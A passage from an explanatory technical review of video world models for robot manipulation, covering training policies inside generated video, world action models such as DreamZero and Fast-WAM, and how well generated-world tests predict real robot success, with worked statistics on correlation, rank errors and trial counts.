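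The researchers trained the generator on 80 recorded attempts by a real two-armed robot. They tested each policy on the robot, with 50 attempts each at righting a bottle, grasping a pen, stacking cups and inserting a test tube. Training inside the repaired generator raised average success by 20.0 points over the starting policy and by 12.0 points over training inside the unrepaired one. Both differences are probably real, because with 200 attempts per policy the margin of error on these differences is at most about 10 points. The 8.0-point gain from training inside the unrepaired generator could be chance. The generator stays fixed while the policy trains, so the researchers suggest alternating between training the generator and the policy in future, as World-VLA-Loop does.

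### Recording demonstrations inside the generator

A person can also control the robot inside the generator to record demonstrations for ordinary imitation learning. In GeniWorld, an image editor moves or replaces objects in a photograph of the table, or alters the surroundings. The generator then animates the edited scene at about 8 frames per second while an operator steers the arm with teleoperation hardware. Some clips come from replaying recorded commands instead.

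Gu and colleagues started with 25 real demonstrations for each of four tasks: moving a bowl, folding a towel, placing a mug and opening a drawer. They added 130 generated demonstrations per task, 65 with objects in new positions and 65 with more varied changes to the scene. Average success of a π₀ policy on the real robot rose from 40.8% to 69.0%. When the team moved the objects, the new-position demonstrations raised success from 37.5% to 62.5%, while the varied ones raised it to only 42.5%. With distracting objects on the table, the varied demonstrations did better, at 63.8% against 38.8% for the new-position ones.

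The comparison doesn't show whether 130 more real demonstrations would have done better. Wang, Syed and colleagues addressed that question in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) by collecting the same number of demonstrations in a generator and on a real robot, from the same starting positions. Policies trained on any mix of the two, from all generated to all real, performed about equally well. The generator stayed stable for more than ten minutes at 15 frames per second on one consumer graphics card. However, it first had to learn each task's physics from recorded robot interaction, so the method still required robot data.

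Human operators don't search for a generator's flaws as reinforcement learning does, but their recordings can still contain errors. If the generator shows a pen rising even though the fingers missed it, the operator will carry on with the task, and the recording will contain a false grasp. These recordings need the same replay checks as any other generated clip.

### General world generators and driving simulators

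Most of these systems adapt a general video generator. World-VLA-Loop, GroundedDream and Prophet build on versions of Nvidia's Cosmos. WoVR and GeniWorld use a 5-billion-parameter version of Wan 2.2, as does ReCal-VLA in its simulated experiments.

Other general generators are interactive from the start, but their controls suit exploration better than manipulation. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, announced in August 2025, turns a written description into a world that a user can move through at 24 frames per second and that stays consistent for a few minutes. Moving through a scene doesn't require predicting whether a grasp will hold, as manipulation does. Runway's GWM-1, announced in December 2025, includes a version for robots that takes robot commands as input. Games are an easier test of training inside a generated world. Dreamer 4 trains a Minecraft agent by reinforcement learning inside a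 video world model learned largely from recorded play.

Driving is closer to practical use. In February 2026, Waymo described a simulator built on Genie 3 that generates camera and lidar data for situations its cars rarely meet. A car's path is fairly predictable from its steering and braking, and a good driver avoids contact, so small errors in simulating contact matter much less than they do for a gripper. The harder part is predicting how other drivers and pedestrians would react to the car. A policy could exploit errors in these predictions too, for example by pulling into gaps that open only because the generated drivers always give way.

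## Policies that predict video while they act

A policy can also run a video model on the robot and use its predictions to choose each movement, as most world action models (WAMs) do. The robot has only a fraction of a second to use each prediction during a task, so a team can't discard bad predictions after a replay check or human review, as it can with training clips.

### Generating a plan and converting it into motion

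UniPi (Du et al., 2023) used a video generator to plan and an inverse dynamics model (IDM) to infer the actions, and the two could learn from different data. *OpenWAM* (Yu, Yuan et al., 2026) points out that UniPi's IDM could train on recordings of clumsy movements, because it only had to learn which movement connects two images.

RIGVid, the system in *Robotic Manipulation by Imitating Generated Videos Without Physical Demonstrations* (2025), works without an IDM. Software tracks the position and orientation of the object through the generated clip, and the robot moves its hand so that the real object follows the same path. If the object doesn't slip, the hand stays in a fixed position relative to it, so

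Hₜ = Oₜ · O₀⁻¹ · H₀

Here Oₜ and Hₜ are matrices that give the position and rotation of the object and the hand at time t, and O₀ and H₀ are their values at the moment of the grasp. The method needs no demonstrations, and it also worked for pouring with a different robot and for using two arms to place a pair of shoes in a box.

RIGVid ignores the hand in the video, so a video where the pen rises even though the fingers missed it should do little harm, as long as the pen's path is right and the robot finds its own grip. If the pen changes length or drifts in depth, the path would still be wrong. RIGVid succeeded more often with better videos, but it did poorly in the Grounded-Dreamer team's tests.

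An IDM can fail to convert a good plan into the right actions. Yu and colleagues adapted a video predictor to four new simulated tasks and left the IDM unchanged. An IDM trained only on successful demonstrations succeeded in 21.5% of attempts. Adding 32,000 simulated recordings of altered actions, such as reversed movements and badly timed grips, raised this to 84.0%. Those actions often accomplish nothing, but they show the IDM what other movements look like. This IDM received only the current image, the robot's state and the predicted frames. Another IDM, trained on the same data but also given the instruction and earlier images, reached 47.0%.

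Generating a clip before every movement is slow. *Fast-WAM* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) measured 810 milliseconds per decision for a current version of this design on a high-end consumer GPU, compared with 190 milliseconds for a similar network that skipped generating the clip.

### Reading the video model before the clip is finished

A policy can save time by stopping the generator early. *mimic-video* (2025) generates a clip only partway, and a separate action network uses the video model's internal features from that point. The early noise-removal steps mostly determine what happens in the clip, so an unfinished clip may already contain the movement. The system needed about a tenth as much robot data as standard VLAs, but it used a single camera view, which makes small depth errors hard to see.

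*iWAM* (Kapoor, Mark et al., 2026) examines predicting video with a single pass through the video model, starting from pure noise. An ordinary generator's best first guess is the average of all the futures it could generate. If the robot could approach a pen from the left or the right, the average shows neither approach. During training, the random noise may also lead to a future in which the robot approaches from the left while the recorded actions approach from the right, so the action network learns to ignore the prediction.

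Their solution uses the fact that flow matching, the training method behind many current video generators, is reversible. Each noise pattern leads to one particular future, so the process can also run backwards from a recorded future to its noise. The team trained a network to make either trip in one jump:

zₛ = zₜ + (s − t) · v

Here z is the video at a stage between clean (0) and pure noise (1), and the network predicts v, the average rate at which z changes between stages t and s. During training, iWAM jumps from the recorded future to the corresponding noise and then begins the jump back. The action network reads the features of that return jump, so its input always matches the recorded actions. On the robot, iWAM starts from random noise and makes one pass. This takes about a sixth as long as generating the video first, but it produces no clip to inspect.

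### Predicting video and actions together

DreamZero, a 14-billion-parameter policy from Nvidia, generates short chunks of video and the matching actions together by removing noise from both. Each chunk covers 1.6 seconds, or 48 actions at 30 per second. Ye, Ge and colleagues trained it on about 500 hours of varied recordings of a two-armed AgiBot robot and tested it in unfamiliar buildings with unfamiliar objects (*World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, 2026). On task types seen in training, its average task progress was 62.2%, compared with 27.4% for the best VLA. On ten new tasks, such as untying shoelaces, the figures were 39.5% and 16.3%.

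These scores include partial credit. On a Franka arm, DreamZero scored 49% for progress on new tasks but completed only 9 of 40 attempts. Two VLAs completed 5 and 3.

The first version of DreamZero took 5.7 seconds on one GPU to compute 1.6 seconds of movement. A robot that waited for each result would have stood still for more than three quarters of the time. Splitting the work between two GPUs, reusing intermediate results and cutting the noise-removal steps to one reduced the time to 150 milliseconds. Going from four steps to one also lowered progress at clearing tables from 83% to 52%. A version trained to choose actions while the video is still noisy recovered most of the loss, reaching 74%. DreamZero still needed two data-centre GPUs to make about seven decisions a second, while some VLAs make more than 20 on a consumer GPU.

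*Cosmos Policy* (2026) predicts much less video. Its 2-billion-parameter network outputs a chunk of actions, a value estimate, and only the camera images for the end of the chunk. When it acts directly, it discards the images and the value. It averaged 93.6% on real two-armed tasks in this mode.

It can also generate several candidate chunks, predict the result of each, and execute the one with the highest value. This raised completion by 12.5% on two difficult real tasks but takes more computation. It also required training on the policy's own attempts because, as the CureWM tests showed, a model trained only on demonstrations can assign nearly the same value to successful and failing actions.

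Yu and colleagues built OpenWAM to compare the possible orders of prediction within one network. It is unrelated to another open framework, also called *OpenWAM* (2026), whose paper came out a month earlier. The table shows success rates on LIBERO, the simulated household tasks, and on three real tasks: toasting bread, finishing a small Rubik's cube and sorting cups.

| Order of prediction | LIBERO-Long | Average of four LIBERO groups | Real robot (136 attempts) |
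|---|---|---|---|
| Video, then actions | 97.8% | 98.6% | 92.1% |
| Video and actions together | 96.6% | 97.6% | 91.9% |
| Actions, then video | 95.4% | 96.8% | Not tested |
| Both at once, with no link between them | 97.0% | 98.0% | Not tested |

The order made little difference. In the last row, the actions don't depend on the predicted video, yet this version did better than two of the others. The real-robot tests didn't include this version, so they don't show whether predicting video helped there.

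### When the robot follows a wrong prediction

Errors in the predicted video can carry over into the robot's movements. For example, the video might show the fingers closing 2 cm behind a pen and the pen rising anyway. If the policy generates video first, its action network follows the video and the robot misses the pen. If the policy generates video and actions together, the same error tends to appear in both. Ye and colleagues found that DreamZero's movements closely matched its predicted video, even when the predicted behaviour was poor.

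The danger is greatest if the next prediction continues from the false frames. Those frames show the pen in the hand, so the policy plans to carry it away, and the robot moves an empty gripper across the table. DreamZero avoids this by replacing its predicted frames with the real camera images after each chunk. The next prediction then starts from images of a closed, empty gripper and a pen still standing, so the error lasts for about one chunk instead of the rest of the task.

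New images reveal the mistake, but few demonstrations show how to recover from it. If the depth error is consistent, the second reach will miss the same way as the first.

Images can also be out of date. DreamZero keeps moving while it computes the next chunk, so the new actions are based on an image taken before the computation began. A hand moving at 20 cm per second travels 3 cm in 150 milliseconds and 16 cm in 810 milliseconds. The delay matters most when something else in the scene is also moving.

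Checking the camera more often doesn't necessarily help. *GreenWAM* (Sidorov, Kornilov and colleagues, 2026) describes a WAM from Sber's robotics lab that predicts video and actions together. Its success in familiar simulated scenes fell by 14.8% when it executed 8 actions instead of 16 before checking the camera again. Chen and colleagues had seen a similar effect when they compared two actions with four.

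### Whether the robot needs to predict video at run time

Yuan and colleagues proposed that video prediction helps mainly during training, by teaching the network how scenes change. Their policy, Fast-WAM, learns to predict both video and actions, but its action network receives only the current image. On the robot, Fast-WAM predicts actions without generating video. The team compared it with two versions that generate video at run time and one that never learned to predict video. All four were built on the same 5-billion-parameter Wan 2.2 generator.

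| Version | RoboTwin | LIBERO |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts video in training only (Fast-WAM) | 91.8% | 97.6% |
| Generates video and actions together | 90.6% | 98.5% |
| Generates video, then actions | 91.3% | 98.0% |
| Never predicts video | 83.8% | 93.5% |

Removing video prediction from training lowered scores by 4 to 8 points, while removing it at run time lowered them by at most 1. Results were similar when a real robot folded towels. The version that never learned video prediction succeeded only 10% of the time, far below the others. The version that generated video before acting succeeded most often of the four, but Fast-WAM finished faster.

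The averages hide large differences between tasks. In RoboTwin's simulated stapler-pressing task, Fast-WAM succeeded in 90% of attempts in clean scenes and 97% in randomised ones, while both versions that generated video scored between 50% and 57%. Those two versions did better than Fast-WAM at moving a stapler onto a pad. Wrong predictions could explain their lower scores on the pressing task, but the study didn't investigate this.

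All these tests resembled the training data. Even the test in randomised RoboTwin scenes came after training on 25,000 demonstrations in randomised scenes. On the benchmark's public leaderboard, where task training uses only 50 demonstrations per task, all in clean scenes, Fast-WAM scores 77.8% in clean scenes and 1.9% in randomised ones. GreenWAM, which generates video, scores 87.0% and 48.1%. The two models differ in too many other ways to conclude that generating video explains the gap, but the scores show how much the earlier result depended on familiar scenes.

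Kapoor and colleagues compared Fast-WAM's design with a video-first policy more directly, using the same video model and the same size of action network for both. They trained one set of policies on DROID, the large dataset of Franka recordings, and tested them on tasks in places that were not in it. They trained another set on LIBERO and tested them on LIBERO-PRO, which changes the objects, their positions, the wording of the instructions or the task itself.

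| Policy | DROID, new simulated scenes | DROID, new real scenes | LIBERO, familiar | LIBERO-PRO, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prediction at run time (Fast-WAM's design) | 9.2% | 13.3% | 97.6% | 51.3% |
| Generates video, then actions | 96.7% | 80.0% | 98.5% | 54.4% |
| iWAM | 93.3% | 85.0% | 99.0% | 54.0% |

Each real-robot figure covers 60 attempts, so the difference between 8 successes and 48 is very unlikely to be due to chance, but iWAM's lead of three successes over the video-first policy could be. iWAM's real-robot figure also comes from a version with a faster action network.

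Without a prediction, the policy sometimes handled objects unrelated to the instruction, or gave up on the right object after a missed grasp. When it had to put three blocks in a bowl, it placed at least one in 80% of attempts but never all three. The video model could predict sensible futures in the same scenes, so the action network was failing to use what the video model had learned. One likely reason is that a network given some representation of the future only has to infer the actions that lead to it, as an IDM does, and that skill should transfer to a new kitchen more easily than deciding what to do.

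These results agree with Fast-WAM's on familiar tasks, where both studies found a gap of about a point. The size of the gap in new scenes is still unsettled. It was 3 points on LIBERO-PRO, or 7 when the video and action parts trained together, and far larger on DROID. Kapoor and colleagues also trained the DROID version of Fast-WAM themselves, and another training recipe might do better. On present evidence, a robot that has to work in unfamiliar places benefits from some prediction at run time, but iWAM's results show that it doesn't need to generate a finished clip.

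Learning from video before any action training also strongly affects a policy's success. Yu and colleagues trained Wan 2.2 further on about 14,600 hours of video of robots and people handling objects, without action labels, and changed it to predict strictly forwards in time. They then trained it as a video-first policy. Its success rate on LIBERO-Long, the group with the longest tasks, was 97.8%, compared with 68.4% when the same policy started from the original Wan 2.2 and 20.0% when it started from random weights. The 29-point gain over the original Wan 2.2 reflects both the extra footage and the change to forward prediction.

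Fast-WAM, which started from the original Wan 2.2, reached 95.2% on the same tasks, and its video-first version reached 97.6%. A high score therefore did not require the extra video training, which may have helped partly by making up for shorter action training (10,000 steps, compared with 20,000 for Fast-WAM). Video training may help more in unfamiliar scenes. When Sidorov and colleagues kept a small share of pure video prediction in GreenWAM's final training, success rose by 8.0 points in randomised scenes and barely changed in clean ones.

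### What the predicted video shows before a failure

Researchers can compare the video a policy predicts with what happens when it acts. Sidorov and colleagues did this for GreenWAM on all 50 RoboTwin tasks. After each chunk, they measured the difference between the predicted frames and those the camera recorded. They used clean scenes like those in the demonstrations, and randomised scenes with new backgrounds, clutter, lighting and table heights.

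In clean scenes, prediction accuracy had little relation to success, which stayed between 86% and 96% for all but the 6% of attempts with the worst predictions. In randomised scenes, success fell from 85% for attempts with the most accurate predictions to 27% for the third of attempts with the least accurate.

An alarm that stopped every attempt in that worst third would have caught nearly half of the failures and interrupted about one in five of the successes, given an overall success rate of about 48% in randomised scenes. This estimate is optimistic, because the error for a whole attempt is known only at the end. A usable alarm would have to work early, and there is some evidence that it could. In randomised scenes, attempts with accurate predictions over the first 100 steps succeeded twice as often as those with poor ones.

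The team also reviewed 20 randomly chosen failures in clean scenes and 20 in randomised ones. In 19 of the 20 clean failures, the predicted video matched what happened, including the failure. It showed blocks stacked in the wrong order, a block the gripper never released or an object dropped beside its target, and the robot then did the same. In 13 of the 20 randomised failures, the policy had misread the changed scene. Either the predicted scene differed from the real one, or the robot grasped a distracting object and the video showed it doing so. With only 20 cases of each kind, the true shares could range from about 76% to 99% in clean scenes and 43% to 82% in randomised ones.

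Ye and colleagues reported that most of DreamZero's failures came from errors in the predicted video rather than in converting it to actions, though they gave no count. This seems to conflict with GreenWAM's clean failures, but DreamZero's tests all took place in unfamiliar settings. Sidorov and colleagues note that the two findings are consistent if prediction errors cause most failures in unfamiliar scenes and poor choices of action cause most failures in familiar ones. GreenWAM's evidence comes only from simulation. On a real humanoid packing a bag, GreenWAM failed too rarely for a similar review, completing 43 of 45 instructions in familiar conditions and 21 of 25 in changed ones.

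When a policy generates video and actions together, the video can be a forecast of actions the policy is already selecting, so a close match between video and movement doesn't mean that the video caused the movement. An accurate video can therefore accompany a bad action, and an inspector needs to check whether the video matches both the instruction and what the camera records next.

| Failure | What the predicted video shows | Check that could catch it |
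|---|---|---|
| Blocks stacked in the wrong order in a familiar scene | The wrong order | Comparing the video with the instruction, before the robot moves |
| Unfamiliar scene misread | A scene that drifts away from the real one | Comparing predicted and real frames after each chunk |
| Wrong object grasped | The robot grasping the wrong object | Comparing the video with the instruction |
| Fingers miss the pen, but the video shows it rising | A successful lift | Comparing the area around the object once the lift should have begun |

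None of these checks is reliable yet. Comparing a video with its instruction requires an automatic judge that works within a fraction of a second, and the judges that screen training clips miss many errors even without a time limit. Video models' bias toward showing success especially affects the last row, because the video shows no warning signs before the grasp.

Comparing whole frames can also miss a failed lift. With the camera in the earlier pen example, a pen 14 cm tall fills about 2,100 pixels of a 640 by 480 image, or less than 1%. If the predicted video shows the pen in the air but the real pen is still on the table, the average difference over the frame barely changes. Tracking the pen would make the difference obvious, but only after the robot has missed.

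Making the policy faster usually leaves engineers less useful video to inspect. If DreamZero runs only one noise-removal step, its video may still be inaccurate when the actions are ready. *Cosmos Policy* predicts images only for the end of each chunk, so they can skip the moment when the fingers close. Fast-WAM and iWAM produce no video while they act. Engineers could run the video model separately to generate a clip, but the actions wouldn't depend on it, so the clip could show a successful grasp when the robot was about to miss.

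## Testing a trained policy before it runs on a robot

Even a carefully screened training set can produce a policy that misses the pen, so the policy itself needs testing. It makes sense to test first in a generated world, then in a physics simulator, and finally in a limited number of real trials. An attempt takes the fewest resources in a generated world and the most on a robot, and each stage removes policies that would waste time in the next.

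| Test | What it can rule out | What it can't rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Generated world | Policies that reach for the wrong object, fail when the background changes, or move towards a hazard | Near misses, slips and wrong forces |
| Physics simulator | Movements that miss, collide or exceed a joint's limits | Failures that depend on real friction, soft materials or real camera images |
| Real trials | Failure rates above a limit set by the number of trials | Failures in conditions that nobody tried |

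Generated attempts take little compute. *RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) ran 4,186 attempts of 30 seconds each in about 100 GPU-hours, or roughly a minute and a half of GPU time per attempt. Making a physics simulator's images match a robot's cameras can take experts months. A team can avoid much of that work by letting the policy act in the generated world and then replaying its commands in a simulated copy of the scene, as in the replay check for training clips. The copy doesn't need realistic images, because the policy has already chosen its movements. For the same reason, the replay can't show how the policy would have reacted to a miss in the simulator.

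A policy should not be tested only in the generator that supplied its training clips. If the clips taught the policy to close its fingers 2 cm behind a pen, the same generator will probably show the pen rising in the test too, and the test will count a success where the real robot would miss. The problem is worse if the policy practised inside the generator and learned to exploit its errors. Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026) saw this in *PlayWorld* when they fine-tuned a policy inside a generator trained only on human demonstrations. The fine-tuning became unstable and lowered the policy's success rate on the real robot.

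Testing a policy with a different generator from the one that made its training video is more reliable, but most generators share the bias towards showing success. A physics simulator makes other kinds of error, such as wrong friction or a slightly wrong shape, so a policy that has learned a generator's mistake is unlikely to pass tests in both a generator and a simulator.

### Scoring a test against reality

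To find out how far to trust a generated test, researchers run the same policies in the generated world and on a real robot and compare the success rates. They usually report two numbers, the Pearson correlation (r) and the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV). If policy i has real success rate xᵢ and predicted success rate yᵢ, with means x̄ and ȳ over all n policies, then

r = Σ (xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[ Σ (xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ (yᵢ − ȳ)² ]

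MMRV measures how badly the test misorders policies. For each pair, let vᵢⱼ be the real gap |xᵢ − xⱼ| if the test puts the two in the wrong order, and 0 if it puts them in the right order. Then

MMRV = (1/n) · Σᵢ maxⱼ vᵢⱼ

Take three policies:

| Policy | Real success | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 50% |
| B | 60% | 55% |
| C | 30% | 20% |

The real rates average 56.7% and the predicted ones 41.7%. The products of the deviations from these averages add up to 817, and the squared deviations add up to 1,267 for the real rates and 717 for the predicted ones, so r = 817 / √(1,267 × 717), or about 0.86. Only A and B are in the wrong order, and their real rates differ by 20 points. The worst violation is therefore 0.20 for A, 0.20 for B and 0 for C, which gives an MMRV of 0.40 / 3, or about 0.13.

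A firm that installed the policy with the highest predicted score would choose B, whose real success rate is 20 points below the best policy's, even though both numbers look respectable. Adding a policy that scores 0% in both the test and the real world raises r to 0.95 and lowers MMRV to 0.10, but the firm would still choose B. A high correlation across policies of very different quality is therefore weak evidence that a test can pick the best of several good ones. It would help to also report the real success rate of the policy the test would have chosen, next to that of the best one.

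Neither number shows whether the predicted rates are right. Subtracting 30 points from every prediction would leave both unchanged.

### The Veo study

Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team checked its Veo-based test against more than 1,600 real trials, using eight versions of a VLA on five tasks. The robot was an ALOHA 2, which has two arms and four cameras. The tasks included putting grapes in a compartment of a box and passing a banana from one hand to the other and then placing it in a bowl.

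The team tiled the four camera views into one picture so the generator predicted them together. They prepared 80 combinations of scene and instruction, varying the objects' positions, the clutter and the backdrop. Some instructions contained typos, and others were in another language or more or less specific than usual. Each policy attempted all 80 on a real robot and in the generated world, starting from the same four camera images. Each generated attempt lasted eight seconds, and people marked it as a success or failure.

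The generated test ranked the eight policies accurately. Its success rates had a strong linear relationship with the real ones but were lower. Errors in the generated video are a likely reason, since an object that suddenly appears beside the gripper can spoil an attempt that would have worked.

Other generators err in the opposite direction, including the two that Shang and colleagues tested. *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025) reports that an early version of the system now called WorldGym underrated actions like those in its training data and overrated unfamiliar ones, though it still ranked the policies correctly. A team therefore can't apply a standard correction to a generated success rate and has to measure the error for its own generator and policies.

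The Gemini team also tested scenes that the policies had never encountered. Google's image editor Nano Banana changed the photograph from the overhead camera, and another version of Veo 2 filled in the other three views to match. The edited scenes had a red, green or blue cloth on the table, a small or large soft toy as a distraction, or an unfamiliar object to handle, such as a teacup or a toy jeep. The team then built matching scenes with real objects to check the predictions for five of the policies.

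For the strongest policy, the generated test predicted that distractions would matter least, the cloth more, and a new object most. The results of the real trials were broadly similar, with an MMRV of 0.06 and an r of 0.86 across the conditions. The videos also showed why new objects were hard. Told to put a pink brush in the bowl, the policy reached for a banana, which was more familiar. An engineer could use this finding to choose what data to collect next, even if the predicted success rate was wrong.

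Across all five policies, predicted and real rates agreed well for the cloth and the distractions. With new objects, every policy did so badly that there was little difference between them for a test to detect.

The last part of the study was red-teaming, a deliberate search for unsafe behaviour. The team generated scenes paired with instructions and used Gemini 2.5 Pro to keep only those that contained a hazard and an ambiguity that took both the picture and the instruction to resolve. They left out plainly dangerous requests, such as pouring bleach on an electronic device, because a filter can reject those without running the policy. In one generated video, the instruction was "Quick, grab the red block!" and the gripper touched a person's hand on its way to the block. In another, the robot closed a laptop while scissors were still lying on it. The team staged both scenes with props, and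 the real robot behaved the same way.

Finding hazards this way is useful because nobody has to risk injury. But the study gives examples without reporting how often the search finds real hazards or misses them, so a search that finds none wouldn't show that a policy is safe.

The team lists several limits. Veo still has trouble with contact, especially with small objects. Eight-second clips are too short for many household tasks, and the team considers consistent generation over a minute or more an unsolved problem. People scored every video, and generation needs to become more efficient. The policies also learned from teleoperated demonstrations, not from Veo's clips, so the agreement might not hold for a policy trained on those clips.

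### Averages and single attempts

Three systems from 2026 produced policy scores that correlated strongly with results on real robots. Jeon and colleagues compared RoboWorld's scores with RoboArena, a public leaderboard based on real trials, and found r = 0.989 over eight policies. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.983 over six policies for its generator, HF-WM, and PlayWorld reached 0.877 over 18 policies. But in *WorldLine* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a generator and an automatic judge correctly classified only 74% of 100 individual attempts as successes or failures. Half were failures, so guessing would have scored 50%.

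These results are compatible because errors on single attempts can cancel out in an average. Suppose a test misreads 26% of real successes as failures and 26% of real failures as successes. A policy with real success rate x then gets a predicted rate of

0.74x + 0.26(1 − x) = 0.26 + 0.48x

Real rates of 80%, 60% and 30% become about 64%, 55% and 40%. The points lie on a straight line, so with enough attempts the correlation r is 1, even though the test is wrong about one attempt in four. But the gaps between policies shrink by half, so it takes many attempts to see them. With 90 attempts each, the test would rank the best two policies in the wrong order about 9% of the time, and with 500 each, about 0.1% of the time. Jeon and colleagues found the same pattern, with the correlation rising as they added attempts.

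The test's errors cancel only if they are the same for every policy. Suppose the 60% policy was trained on the generator's clips, and its failures therefore look like successes 60% of the time instead of 26%. Its predicted success rate rises to 68%, which puts it ahead of the 80% policy. With more attempts, the test would produce this wrong ranking more consistently.

A test that is 74% accurate is also poor at finding individual failures. If a good policy fails in 50 of 1,000 attempts, the test would flag 37 of those failures, but also 247 of the 950 successes. Only 13% of the flagged attempts would be real failures. Comparing attempts can still help. In the RoboTwin simulator, Zheng and colleagues generated the outcomes of 32 candidate movements, had a vision-language model choose the most promising, and executed it. This raised the success rate of π0.5 by 19.1 percentage points.

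The high correlations also depend on how each team ran its test. HF-WM received the first camera image and the commands that a policy had given in a real session, then predicted the video. This checks the generator and its judge, but someone has to run the robot first. The generated video also repeats chance errors from the real session, such as a bad reach, because it follows the same commands. The close agreement (an average error of 2.4 points and an MMRV of 0.002) is therefore easier to achieve than if the policy had chosen its movements from generated images.

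RoboWorld ran the policies on generated images, and only the starting images were real. Its judge gives each attempt 0 to 5 points for progress. The judge checks the wrist camera's view for generation errors and the two fixed views for progress, so a policy keeps the credit it earned before an error such as an object vanishing. Earlier systems, including WorldEval and WorldGym, scored only whether the attempt succeeded. Scoring RoboWorld's videos that way lowered the rank correlation with the leaderboard from 0.970 to 0.922. Progress points rank policies well but don't predict how often a robot will finish the job.

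Jeon and colleagues also edited the starting images to show places such as a spacecraft and a mine tunnel, and the scores still correlated with the leaderboard (r = 0.970). Nobody ran the robots in those places, so the correlation doesn't show that the ranking would be right there.

PlayWorld's lower figure may partly reflect noise in the real results. Yin and colleagues gave each policy 20 real trials and 50 generated ones. If the true success rates averaged 50% with a standard deviation of 25 points, even a perfect generator would reach an r of only about 0.91 with so few trials. Their policies were also a harder test of the generator than those on a leaderboard, because they varied in the amount and quality of their training data and failed in many different ways.

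Comparing similar policies is even harder. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) computed r separately for each of 20 RoboTwin tasks, using five policies, three of which were versions of π0.5. Averaged over the tasks, r was 0.597 for the best of seven generators and below 0.1 for four of them. Chance doesn't explain these low values, because rerunning the same policies in the simulator gave 0.942. The Veo study shows that a generator can rank versions of one policy, but a team shouldn't assume that its own generator can.

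### Correcting falsely shown successes

Training the generator on more failures can make a generated test more reliable. Yin and colleagues had a robot play with objects on its own for up to eight hours at a stretch. A vision-language model proposed tasks, and a VLA tried them and often failed. Thirty hours of this play gave the generator many examples of missed grasps, slips and collisions. Success bias was the most common error in generators trained on human demonstrations.

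CureWM, described earlier, corrects this bias with the recorded outcomes of altered actions. *DreamTrue* (Li, Li et al., 2026) avoids collecting new outcomes. The team altered the end of a recorded movement and had the generator predict what follows. Some errors are visible even when the true outcome is unknown, such as an object that rises after the fingers have missed it. The team had people label defects in 44,900 generated videos and trained a vision-language model on those labels. They then used the model's scores as a reward to train the generator, through reinforcement learning, to produce fewer such defects.

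On 160 altered movements, the share of videos with an implausible interaction fell from 48.1% to 6.3%, as judged by three people. A rival generator, GE-Sim 2.0, was already at 7.5%, a difference of two videos. The results on policy scores are more relevant to testing. Li and colleagues took 240 attempts by four policies on three RoboTwin tasks, each in an easy and a hard setting, and had people judge the generated version of each attempt. The average error in the success rate was 7.08 points, compared with 12.92 for the baseline. With ten attempts for each of the 24 combinations of policy, task and setting, these errors add up to net miscounts of 17 and 31 attempts.

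The errors of the baseline followed a pattern. A straight line through its results was

predicted = 0.919 × real + 0.087

so a policy that always failed would appear to succeed almost 9% of the time. For DreamTrue the line was 1.032 × real − 0.009, which is almost exact. The comparison was with a physics simulator and not with a real robot, and the generator replayed recorded commands, as HF-WM did. Li and colleagues warn that when the view is blocked, their reward model may reward a video that looks plausible but is physically wrong.

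### How and where a policy fails

A generated test can correctly predict how often a policy fails but be wrong about why. An engineer who sees a policy drop blocks in the generated world will collect more examples of careful placing, which is wasted effort if the real robot never picks the blocks up. To test for this in WorldFailBench, Zhang and colleagues ran the same policies from the same starting scenes in a reference environment and in up to seven generators. The reference environments were two simulators, LIBERO and RoboTwin, and a real G1 humanoid. Experts then labelled the type and stage of every failure.

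A policy's failure can be in planning, such as reaching for the wrong object, or in execution, such as dropping the right one. On RoboTwin, the generators' estimates of how often each type occurred were off by 16 to 34 points on average, while repeat runs in the simulator differed by about 6.

The generators were also poor at predicting where in a task a policy would fail. When arranging blocks by size in the simulator, Fast-WAM failed to grasp the small block in 66% of attempts and failed at placing in 16%. In DreamDojo's videos, the same policy failed at that grasp in 6% of attempts and at placing in 46%. Even for the generator with the highest success correlation (0.597), the stages where it predicted different policies would fail had almost no relation (0.052) to the stages where they actually failed.

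The generators' third weakness was predicting the effect of small changes in a scene. The team looked for pairs of similar conditions where a policy's success rate dropped by at least 30 percentage points from one to the other, then tested whether the generators showed the drop. In one case, a policy always picked up a bottle when it was turned to −60° but never when it was turned to −80°. Four of the seven generators predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and the other two predicted a drop of 20 percentage points instead of 100.

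Across 60 such pairs and seven generators, 400 of the 420 predicted changes were too small. A generated test will therefore tend to make a policy look more robust than it is. Using a second generator as a judge won't necessarily reveal the first one's errors, because all seven erred mostly in the same direction. To find the angle at which a grasp stops working, a team should vary it in a simulator or on the robot.

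The results cover a limited set of tasks. They are also for whole systems, so they don't show which part of a generator causes errors.

### How many real trials a claim needs

Real trials are the only direct measure of how often a robot fails, but a short run of successes proves less than it seems to. If a policy fails with probability p and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run is the one that makes this chance 5%:

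p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate that the trials can't exclude (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A robot that fails one time in eight could still succeed in twenty trials in a row. Ruling out a failure rate above 1% takes about 300 trials if none fail, 473 if one fails, or 628 if two fail. At two minutes per trial, 300 trials take ten hours, and the 3,000 failure-free trials needed to rule out a rate above 0.1% take 100 hours.

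The limit applies only to conditions like those in the trials. Three hundred successes with one mug on one table give an upper limit on the failure rate for that mug on that table. If the robot will work in 30 kitchens, ten trials in each are more informative than 300 in one, although trials in the same kitchen aren't fully independent, so the true limit is somewhat higher.

Comparing two policies also takes more trials than most studies run. A team needs about 80 trials per policy to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 80% and 60% success, and about 290 to detect one between 80% and 70%. Testing in generated video can save much of this work by removing the clearly worse versions before the robot trials.

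Generated attempts can also reduce the number of real trials needed to estimate a success rate. The team runs the policy from the same starting positions in both worlds, and from many more positions in the generated world alone. It then corrects the real average according to how easy those shared positions were compared with the rest. With plenty of generated attempts, the number of real trials needed falls from n to

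n · (1 − ρ²)

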